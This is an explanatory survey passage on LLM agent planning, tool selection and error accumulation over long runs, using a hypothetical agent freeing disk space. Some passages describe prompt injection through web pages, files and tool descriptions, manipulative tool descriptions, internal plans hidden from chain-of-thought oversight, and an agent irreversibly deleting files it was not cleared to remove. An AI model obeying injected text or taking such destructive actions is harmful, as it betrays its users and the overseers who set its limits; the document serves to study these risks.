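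Both of these methods follow a single line of steps. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) has the model propose several possible next steps, judge how promising each is, and continue from the best few. If a line leads nowhere, the program returns to an earlier one. In tests on the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic, GPT-4 solved 4% of the games when it wrote out a single line of reasoning and 74% with this method.

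The computation required depends on how much of the tree the program explores. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 3^10 = 59,049 complete sequences. If the program keeps only the best five partial sequences at each step, it has to judge at most 15 candidates per step, or 150 in all. That is feasible but still takes far more computation than writing one sequence. A wrong judgement can also discard the only sequence that would have worked, and the model that proposes the steps also judges them.

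A program can abandon an arithmetic step without consequence, but an agent that has deleted "old_exports" can't return to the state before the deletion. Search is therefore safe for agents only when the steps are imagined or the harness can reset the environment.

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) uses decomposition, which means breaking a task into smaller tasks, but only when the agent fails at the task as it stands:

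```
solve(task, depth):
    attempt the task directly
    if the attempt succeeded:     return success
    if the depth limit is reached: return failure
    split the task into parts and call solve(part, depth + 1) on each
```

An easy task therefore takes one attempt, and a hard one is split into as many levels as it needs. The method depends on recognising failure. In *ADaPT*, the model itself reports whether its attempt succeeded, so if it wrongly reports success, the task is never split. A failed attempt may also have changed something. If the parts interfere with each other, as the two halves of the block tower do, solving one can undo the work done on another.

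### An outside checker

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that language models can't plan but can help other programs plan. In their LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes a plan and separate programs check it. If a check fails, the framework adds the criticism to the prompt and the model tries again, until a plan passes or the budget runs out. The framework uses separate programs because models were poor at finding their own mistakes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) summarises studies by Kaya Stechly and colleagues in which language models struggled to correct themselves on planning tasks and writing out a chain of thought helped only a little.

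With a reliable checker, the combined system returns only valid plans, even if the model's proposals are often wrong. It requires repeated calls to the model, as well as the formal description that classical planners also need. The checker guarantees only that a plan is valid according to that description. In the disk example, a check that 20 GB will be free by 02:00 would be easy to write, but a plan to delete "old_exports" would pass it. To reject that plan, the checker would need information about whether anyone still uses the files, which the agent has not found out.

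### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

Kambhampati's scepticism rested largely on PlanBench, a set of planning tests that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its block-stacking tasks, known as Blocksworld, have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer, according to Corrêa and colleagues. Valmeekam and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved about a third of them.

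They then disguised the same tasks by replacing the names of actions and facts with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast". The rules and solutions were otherwise unchanged, so a classical planner would do as well as before. GPT-4 solved fewer than 5% of them. People would probably find the disguised version harder too, but a fall to almost nothing suggests that GPT-4's successes came mostly from familiarity with text about stacking blocks.

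Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering, did much better. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of larger tasks with six to twenty blocks.

### Comparisons with classical planners

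Corrêa and colleagues gave language models much harder tasks, with up to 477 blocks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including lift control, delivery by truck and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each model received the PDDL files and had one attempt per task, without tools. The validation program VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names.

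| System | Ordinary tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's total is remarkable because the planner it beat, Scorpion Maidu, won the competition's track for finding any valid plan. But the model may not be the better planner. It led by 11 tasks overall but won in four domains and lost in the other four, so a different choice of domains could easily have reversed the result. It solved 44 of 45 tasks about preparing sandwiches for children, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 of 45 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 31.

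The results on the disguised tasks are more interesting, because those tasks were the original reason for doubt. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks. Its reasoning text shows that it often recognised the underlying puzzle, such as Sokoban from the grid and the pushing rule, so earlier exposure may have helped in those cases. But it lost only seven tasks in total across the four domains it never identified. This is good evidence that recent models can work from the structure of a task without familiar names.

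The models also wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729. They needed far more computing resources than the classical planners, which run on a single processor core and typically finish in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone requires over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

Researchers still describe the state of the field quite differently. *SokoBench* (2026) says that existing tests show limited planning ability, especially on longer and more complex problems, and cites Kambhampati's 2024 paper. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) says that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro match LAMA, though in the figures above only GPT-5 does. The two papers differ partly because they cite results for different generations of models. But the *SokoBench* assessment is reasonable for Sokoban, the puzzle it uses, since even Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15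 of the 45 Sokoban tasks.

These comparisons also count any valid plan as a success. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it. They noticed that Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. That is the best plan for the three blocks above, but it wastes moves when part of a tower is already in place.

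A PDDL task also gives the solver every relevant fact, whereas an agent on a real server has to discover the facts itself. A high score on the competition tasks is weak evidence that an agent will look for the right ones.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. The other puzzles were a jumping game with checkers, a river crossing and a version of Blocksworld.

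Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write a long chain of thought with versions of the same models that don't, taking 25 samples at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. Near the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers game.

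Within days, Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He found that the researchers had mistakenly counted unsolvable river crossings as failures. The puzzle involves pairs of people who must cross under certain restrictions, and with a boat for three it can't be solved for six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms this, giving the general rule that a boat for k people, with k at most 3, can get at most 2k − 1 pairs across. It also repeats the experiment with only solvable cases.

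Lawsen also argues that models stop writing out Tower of Hanoi solutions because the solutions are so long. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always produced a correct one. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

Lawsen's correction of the river crossing puzzle is right, but it affects only the largest cases of that puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 moves. Lawsen's argument about length is weaker. By his own estimate of ten tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi take about 2,550 tokens, against a limit of 64,000, yet most models were failing before nine disks. He says that the models choose to stop early. That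 would explain an abbreviated answer but not an illegal move in the middle of a list, which Shojaee and colleagues also found, in one case before move 50. The short program isn't strong evidence of planning either, since solving the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could reproduce the solution from memory.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) raises a similar concern that, in the original test, a model asked for the whole solution at once may be recalling one from its training data. The paper's version is closer to how agents work, because the model moves one disk per tool call, and the environment blocks illegal moves and returns the new position.

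Of the claims in *The Illusion of Thinking*, the suggestion of a fundamental barrier has held up least well. The paper tested models from early 2025 or before, and Corrêa and colleagues collected long valid plans from later models, which shows that the point of collapse can move a long way. Neither result settles how errors build up over very long tasks, because that depends on how well models recover from mistakes as well as how well they plan.

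### Planning inside the network

The plans described so far were all written text, but a model might also form a plan internally before writing any of it down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, by asking it to complete rhyming couplets. When given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

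The researchers tracked features, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the new line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and find a rhyme at the end.

An active feature may have no influence on the output, so the researchers tested these features by intervening on them. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, it ended in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model completed 25 other poems. In 70% of cases the line ended in the inserted word, and the model adjusted the words before it to fit, as in "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the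 rabbit couplet, the intervention worked only at the line break.

This is convincing evidence that the model chose some words in advance. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some features. The method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Later work has found much less internal planning in other models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Only the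 largest model reliably wrote "an". Suppressing the representation of "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening it helped models that had got it wrong.

The results were weaker for the couplets. The larger Qwen models carried the rhyme forward from the first line, and changing the rhyme there often changed the final word. But the words in between didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words had, so the models mostly failed the second condition. They seemed to start the second line with little preparation and recall the rhyme near its end.

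Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap between a model containing information and using it. They studied the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a simple statistical test could detect the coming rhyme in the network's activity at the line break, more clearly in larger models. Yet only Gemma-3-27B relied on that activity, while the others kept drawing on the rhyme word in the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar difference between Gemma2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

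Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training explains some of this. In ordinary pretraining, the network always predicts the next word from the correct text so far, so a wrong choice of "a" or "an" never affects its later predictions. In reinforcement learning it continues from its own output, which may favour planning more strongly. Developers train agents with reinforcement learning, so the small models in these studies may not be a good guide to how agents plan.

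Internal plans matter for oversight because a person reading the chain of thought won't see them. But choosing a rhyme seven words ahead is much simpler than forming a hidden plan for a task, and Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning of any kind. Whether having a plan amounts to having an intention is a separate question.

### Dividing the work among several agents

An agent can also give parts of a task to other agents, usually called subagents. Commonly, one model acts as an orchestrator, which splits the task and sends each subagent a message describing its part. Each subagent works through its own loop with its own context and returns a result, and the orchestrator combines the results. The subagents can work at the same time, and none of them needs the whole history in its context.

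Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when this helps. Across 260 configurations of models and tasks, they compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents: working separately, reporting to an orchestrator, debating with each other, and combining the last two. They kept the tools and prompts the same and let the single agent take as many steps as a whole team. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

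| Test | Kind of work | One agent, success (%) | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8 | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9 | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2 | −2.1% | −14.9% |
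| PlanCraft | Making items in *Minecraft* | 56.8 | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than one agent, but the results differed enormously between tasks. The financial questions are easy to divide because one subagent can read company filings while another reads the news, and neither needs the other's result. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the crafting needed its own agent.

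Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a rough guide at best, because on WorkBench a team still outperformed a single agent that succeeded 63% of the time. The single agent also succeeded more than 45% of the time on PlanCraft, so the steep losses there could reflect the high starting point as well as the dependence between steps. The two software tests used only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences in their results mean little.

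The study's error figures, a 17.2-fold increase when agents worked separately and a 4.4-fold increase under an orchestrator, are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not counts of mistakes. The number of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. In the study's statistical model, the estimate of extra work had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other factors such as efficiency.

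Overhead is a more reliable objection to using teams. Depending on the arrangement, the teams had between 58% and 515% more overhead than one agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use in teams that build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, but total use kept rising as the team grew.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for doubting teams. If Y is a message based on some material X, and Z is an answer based only on Y, then Z can't contain more information about X than Y did:

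```
X → Y → Z     implies     I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)
```

I is the amount of information that two things share. Each handover can therefore lose information but can't restore it. In tests with three model families, a single agent matched or beat the teams on questions that require several linked facts when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. The argument is weaker when the material is too long for one context, because a single agent then loses information too.

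A limit on a task, like a fact, can get lost when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the administrator has said that nothing belonging to the accounts department may be deleted, but the orchestrator only tells a subagent to free 5 GB from "old_exports". The subagent's context then contains the job without the restriction, and its delete command will look reasonable in its own log even if it removes the department's files.

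## How an agent chooses its tools

At step 7, the agent with the full disk can use its shell to delete "old_exports" or its messaging tool to ask the administrator about it. The model chooses by writing a tool call, and no separate program compares the two options.

### From a description to a call

As Faghih, Wang and colleagues explain in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), a model normally sees only three things about a tool: its name, a description of what it does, and a schema, which sets out the arguments it accepts. The agent's messaging tool might appear in the context like this:

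```
{"name": "send_email",
 "description": "Send an email to one person.",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "to":      {"type": "string", "description": "Email address"},
     "subject": {"type": "string"},
     "body":    {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]}}
```

To ask about the folder, the model could then write:

```
{"name": "send_email",
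 "arguments": {
   "to": "admin@example.com",
   "subject": "Space for tonight's backup",
   "body": "Does anyone still need old_exports? Deleting it frees 30 GB."}}
```

It could also continue with an ordinary sentence and call nothing. Leaving aside any reasoning that it writes beforehand, the probability of a particular call is a product of three factors:

```
π(a_t|h_t)  =  π(call|h_t) · π(tool|h_t, call) · π(arguments|h_t, call, tool)
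```

The model has to start a call, name a tool and fill in the arguments. Software can force the arguments to fit the schema, which guarantees that an email tool's "to" field contains text but not that the address is right.

### How models learn to use tools

Toolformer, which Timo Schick and colleagues introduced in 2023, showed that a model could learn to use tools largely from examples it generated itself. The model inserted possible calls to tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, into ordinary text. The researchers ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following text easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with those calls included. Because these tools only returned information, the model learned where a result would be useful but learned nothing about actions that change things.

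Developers then built large sets of supervised examples, each pairing a request and a list of tools with the correct tool call. One collection, ToolLLM, covers more than 16,000 real APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another). But examples of correct calls don't teach a model when not to call a tool. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, point out that public training sets contain many cases where the model should call a tool and far fewer where it should ask a question or admit that it can't help.

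In a model with 8 billion weights, adding the missing cases to the supervised examples cut the rate at which the model called a tool when it had none from 19% to 7%. It also made the model too cautious, and its score for correct calls on a standard test fell from 62.2% to 57.5%. Preference training, which shows the model a good reply alongside a bad one, cut the rate to 1.2% and left the score almost unchanged at 62.5%. In a model half the size, though, preference training also reduced accuracy on correct calls somewhat.

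Reinforcement learning lets the model practise on whole tasks, and the reward can discourage wasted calls. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) applied this to agents that answer questions about images. Repeat calls for the same evidence fell from 13.5% to 1.0% of all calls. Picking the wrong tool remained the most common fault in every model tested, so discouraging wasted calls doesn't by itself teach a model to choose the right tool.

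### The Model Context Protocol and large collections

An agent can also receive tools that its model was not trained on. Many now come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A developer runs a server that lists tools with their descriptions and schemas, and any compatible application can connect to the server and pass the list to its model.

MCP standardises the connection but leaves the wording to each developer. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, analysed records of 367,174 MCP tools from five public registries. They found 169 tools called "send_email", with 78 different sets of parameters.

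No application can put hundreds of thousands of tool descriptions into one context. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, in which a program finds the tools whose descriptions best match the request, adds that shortlist to the context, and lets the model pick. Anthropic also offers a tool that lets the model search for other tools. Searching saves a lot of context, but the model may never see a suitable tool if its description is unusual.

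### Four decisions and four kinds of error

An agent has to decide whether to call a tool, which one to call and what arguments to give it, and then interpret the result. It can get any one of these steps wrong even if it gets the others right.

| Decision | Possible error | In the disk example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use a tool | Guessing, or making a needless call | Stating how much space is free without checking |
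| Which tool | Choosing one that doesn't suit the step | Deleting the folder when the agent needed to ask about it |
| What arguments | Naming the wrong object or inventing a value | Deleting "exports" instead of "old_exports" |
| How to read the result | Ignoring it or concluding too much from it | Treating 14 months without changes as proof that nobody needs the files |

Models are still unreliable at deciding whether to use a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested seven models on six tasks and found that they called tools they didn't need and skipped tools that would have helped. Prompting is an imprecise fix. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), prompts that discouraged tool use also suppressed calls on hard tasks, where the model needed them. Asking Llama-3.3-70B to reason before acting cut its accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, because the model wrote that it would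 call a tool but never produced a valid call.

Some of the missing judgement seems to be inside the network. *To Call or Not to Call* trained a small estimator on a model's internal activity, and it predicted whether the model needed a tool better than the model's own statements did. The estimator was less successful at predicting whether the tool would help, which makes sense because that depends on something outside the model.

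A reasonable tool call can still turn out badly, so evaluators also need to consider what the model could have known when it made the call. In *PRIOR* (2026), a judge model sees the history up to a call but not the call's result or the correct answer. It decides whether the first call was justified and, separately, whether the tool and arguments of each call fit the next step. This is a fair way to assess a call, but it covers only runs in which the model attempted one, so a model isn't penalized for guessing when it should have looked something up.

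### What the benchmarks show

Early tests checked whether a model could write a valid tool call, and later ones checked whether it could complete a whole task, according to the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026). The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) now includes both. In its simpler tasks, the model receives a request and one or more function descriptions, and must write the correct call or calls, or none if no function fits. The test software breaks each call into its grammatical parts and compares them with the correct answer, so the order of arguments doesn't matter, but a number in place of text counts as an error. This method can cover thousands of functions because nobody has to run them, but it doesn't show what a call would have done.

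Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, report that leading models excel at single exchanges but still have trouble with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on changing circumstances. Version 4 of the leaderboard, from July 2025, added web search and memory tasks, which make up 40% of the overall score, while conversations with several turns make up another 30%. LLM Reference's *BFCL* page, an unofficial tracker, listed scores from 7.2 to 77.5 for 56 model variants in October 2026. The page doesn't record how the top result was obtained, so its scores are only a rough indication of how well models perform.

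When2Call tests the decision to call a tool. It has 3,652 questions, none of which a model can answer without a tool. Depending on the question, the right response is to call a tool, ask for a missing detail, or say that the available tools can't do the job. On a sample of 300 questions, GPT-4-Turbo responded correctly 64.3% of the time and GPT-4o 61.3%. On the full test, Llama 3.1 70B chose a tool call for 57% of the questions that came with no tools. These models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. The test still shows why a high score for well-formed calls is not enough, since a well-formed call can contain an address that the user never gave.

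τ-bench comes closest to checking consequences. In this test, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in *τ-bench* (2024), the agent works in customer service, follows a company's rules, and talks to a customer whom another language model simulates. The test compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail version has 115 tasks, such as returns and address changes, and 15 tools, of which seven can change the database.

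Yao and colleagues also measured reliability by repeating each task. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, pass^k is the chance that k attempts picked from those n all succeeded, averaged over the tasks:

```
pass^k  =  average over tasks of   C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. An agent that succeeds six times out of eight has a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 54%, and a pass^8 of zero. GPT-4o completed under half of the tasks overall, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. A shop that relied on it would have had to expect customers with the same request to get different outcomes.

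Scores have since risen a lot. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools, as in a technical support call where the agent asks someone to change a setting on their phone. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% on these, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page. An agent with that success rate would get through eight attempts in a row about 95% of the time if its failures were independent. They usually aren't, and a single average doesn't show whether they all come from the same few tasks. On the newer τ³-bench, the best of four scores on LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* page in June 2026 was 72.9%, and all four came from the models' own developers.

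Mistakes in testing can also distort these comparisons. In December 2025, Princeton researchers removed one group of results from their *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's worked examples included test questions. They have since paused adding new models there to focus on measuring reliability.

### Choosing between equivalent tools

All of these tests have right answers. To find out what influences a model's choice when no tool is best, Faghih and colleagues took BFCL questions that needed one tool and added a copy of that tool with the same interface. They changed only the copy's description and ran each question with the tools in both orders. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model called each tool correctly, and some models called both.

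| What the edited description added | GPT-4.1, edited / original (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, edited / original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A claim to be the most effective tool, for use whenever possible | 78.3 / 10.5 | 66.9 / 8.5 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 79.7 / 18.6 | 47.7 / 27.1 |
| A claim that over 100,000 users trust it | 57.9 / 45.0 | 38.2 / 37.8 |
| An example of its use | 47.3 / 41.9 | 46.7 / 29.3 |
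| Several of these edits together | 75.6 / 6.2 | 69.6 / 6.2 |

The order of the tools also mattered. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 called the first tool correctly on 80.2% of the questions and the second on 13.6%. A longer chain of thought may not make a model less susceptible to a tool's description, since the reasoning model o4-mini responded most strongly to the claim of effectiveness.

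Blankenstein and colleagues found similar biases without adding any advertising. They gave seven models groups of five real APIs that did the same job, with 100 requests per group, and rotated the order. An unbiased model would choose each API a fifth of the time. They measured the distance from that ideal as

```
δ  =  ½ · Σ |P_i − 1/5|
```

where P_i is the share of choices that went to API i. They calculated the same figure for positions in the list and averaged the two. The results ran from 0.25 to 0.38, so between a quarter and two fifths of the choices would have had to go elsewhere. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the request. Further training on text about a single API also made a model favour that API's provider.

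Li and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and changed one item at a time. They described the choices with a statistical model:

```
Pr(tool i)  =  exp(β·x_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(β·x_j + γ_j)
```

Here x_i is 1 if tool i has one version of the item and 0 if it has the other, β is the effect of that difference, and γ_i is the effect of the tool's position. When two tools are in equally good positions, the difference multiplies the odds of choosing the tool with x_i = 1 by e^β. Schemas had the largest effects. Among statistically clear results, the median β was 3.82 for schemas, which multiplies the odds by about 46, and 1.48 for server names, which multiplies them by about 4.

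Renaming a tool's "to" parameter "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of choices from the expected half to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" seems to call for an account number, when the user has supplied an email address. If so, the models chose sensibly given the text. When the user asked for a copy to be sent to a second person and only one tool had a field for it, all five models picked that tool every time, even when it was listed second.

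Models don't choose tools arbitrarily, and their preferences rarely did harm in these experiments because the tools were interchangeable. But Li and colleagues never ran the tools, and a model that sees only text can't check whether it is accurate. Faghih and colleagues conclude that making models less sensitive to wording can't fully solve the problem, because nothing ensures that a tool's description matches what it does. They propose giving models records of how each tool has behaved in earlier use. Blankenstein and colleagues propose a simpler method, filtering for suitable tools and then picking one at random. That would remove the favouritism, but it wouldn't detect a suitable-looking tool with a harmful side effect.

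Reinforcement learning teaches a model the consequences of some tool choices, if it practised with the same shell or file editor it later uses. When the model first encounters a tool through MCP, it has only the description and what it learned from similar tools to go on until it makes a call and sees the result. Calling a tool to find out how it works is reasonable for a search tool, but a poor approach for a tool that deletes things.

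### Reading, deleting and general-purpose tools

To a model, a tool that reads and a tool that deletes can look almost the same. In simplified form:

```
{"name": "list_folder",    "parameters": {"path": "string"}}
{"name": "remove_folder",  "parameters": {"path": "string"}}
```

Both tools take a path, and a call to either is one short piece of JSON. A person deleting a folder might hesitate because they remember losing files. The model has no such signal unless the tool's name, its description or the model's training supplies one. Here the names clearly do. But a tool called "tidy_folder", described as "Makes space in a folder", would closely match a request to free disk space without revealing whether the files survive. BFCL compares the grammatical parts of a call, so a correct call to any of these tools gets the same credit. In τ-bench, the difference shows up only if the final database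 is wrong.

A shell makes this harder still because the same tool can both read and delete. Its schema may require only one argument, a string called "command", so checking free space with "df -h" and deleting a folder with "rm -r old_exports" are both valid calls. The agent's important decision is then which command to write. An administrator who permits the shell permits both commands, unless the harness also inspects them or the operating system limits what they can do.

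A shell also allows an effectively unlimited range of actions. A tool that clears one of three named caches allows only three calls, and a developer can test them all. In a shell, 95 printable characters give about 10^39 possible strings of 20 characters. Nearly all of them are meaningless as commands, but the useful ones include commands to download a program, write a new one and run it. Developers provide a shell for the same reason that nobody can list everything an agent might do with it. A log-clearing tool would be safer, but an agent limited to it couldn't have found the 30 GB folder.

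### When a result changes the next choice

An agent chooses each action based on its history, which includes the result of every earlier tool call. A web page, a file or an error message can therefore change what the agent does next. For example, if a command fails and the error message includes advice to rerun it with administrator rights, the agent becomes more likely to do so, whether or not that is appropriate.

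Attackers exploit this through prompt injection: they put instructions into material that an agent will read, so that it follows them instead of its user. Message roles offer only partial protection, because the model learns to respect them through training, and no barrier in the network separates instructions from data. Faghih and colleagues cite work showing that such attacks can also use tool descriptions to leak a user's information. A tool's description is in the context from the start, so it can influence the agent even if the agent never calls the tool.

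Text can redirect an agent without anybody intending it. Suppose the agent with the full disk opens a file inside "old_exports" and finds the line "Superseded, safe to remove". A delete command becomes much more probable at the next step. If the note refers to the whole folder, the agent has found the information it was missing, but it may well issue the same command even if somebody wrote the note years ago about a single spreadsheet.

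## Errors, recovery and persistence over long runs

The agent with the full disk has taken only six steps so far, but an agent repairing a large program may take hundreds. Over that many steps, even a small chance of error at each one can make the whole run likely to fail. The risk depends on whether the agent notices its errors and can undo them, and on what it tries next when a step fails.

### The arithmetic of long runs

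Suppose that each step succeeds with probability s, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the run. Then:

```
P(all n steps succeed)          =  s^n
steps at which P falls to 50%   =  ln(0.5) / ln(s)
```

| Reliability of one step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | almost 0% | about 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | about 69 steps |
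| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | about 693 steps |

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors. Its effective reliability becomes

```
s'  =  1 − (1 − s)(1 − c)
```

With s = 0.99 and c = 0.9, this gives 0.999. Repairing nine in ten errors therefore moves the 50% point from 69 steps to 693, as would making a tenth as many errors.

Checking can also do harm through false alarms, especially when most steps are already correct. If the agent wrongly "repairs" a share f of its correct steps, its reliability is s(1 − f) + (1 − s)c. With the same s and c, spoiling 1% of the correct steps lowers reliability to 0.9891, slightly worse than not checking.

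In real runs, later steps depend on earlier ones. If an agent misreads its goal at the start, every later step may follow correctly from the misreading, and the run still fails. Steps also differ in difficulty. For example, reading a folder's size is easier than working out who needs the files. An agent also cannot repair every error it notices, because some actions, such as deletions, may be permanent.

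### When earlier errors lead to later ones

A model might fail at a long task because it plans badly or because it makes mistakes carrying out a good plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated these causes by giving the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

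All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant reliability of 0.99 per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for because it assumes constant reliability.

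The cause might have been the growing length of the context or the mistakes in it. To find out, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It is consistent with pretraining, because a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

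Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have made them less inclined to continue patterns in the context. For models without such training, deleting the earlier turns helped, while prompting them to check their own answers only partly helped.

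This is good evidence that errors can cause further errors, though the task is artificial and an agent on a current reasoning model is probably less prone to this effect. But the reasoning models could ignore their earlier answers because the dictionary and all the words were still in the context, which let them recalculate the total. An agent that has wrongly noted that the accounts department approved a deletion may have nothing to check the note against. Deleting the history is also a poor remedy for an agent, since it can remove the user's restrictions along with the mistakes.

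Sinha and colleagues argue that the Tower of Hanoi failures in *The Illusion of Thinking* were also failures of execution, because the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. They measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120.

### A million steps without an error

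In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At 99.9% reliability per move, the chance of finishing without an error would have been effectively zero.

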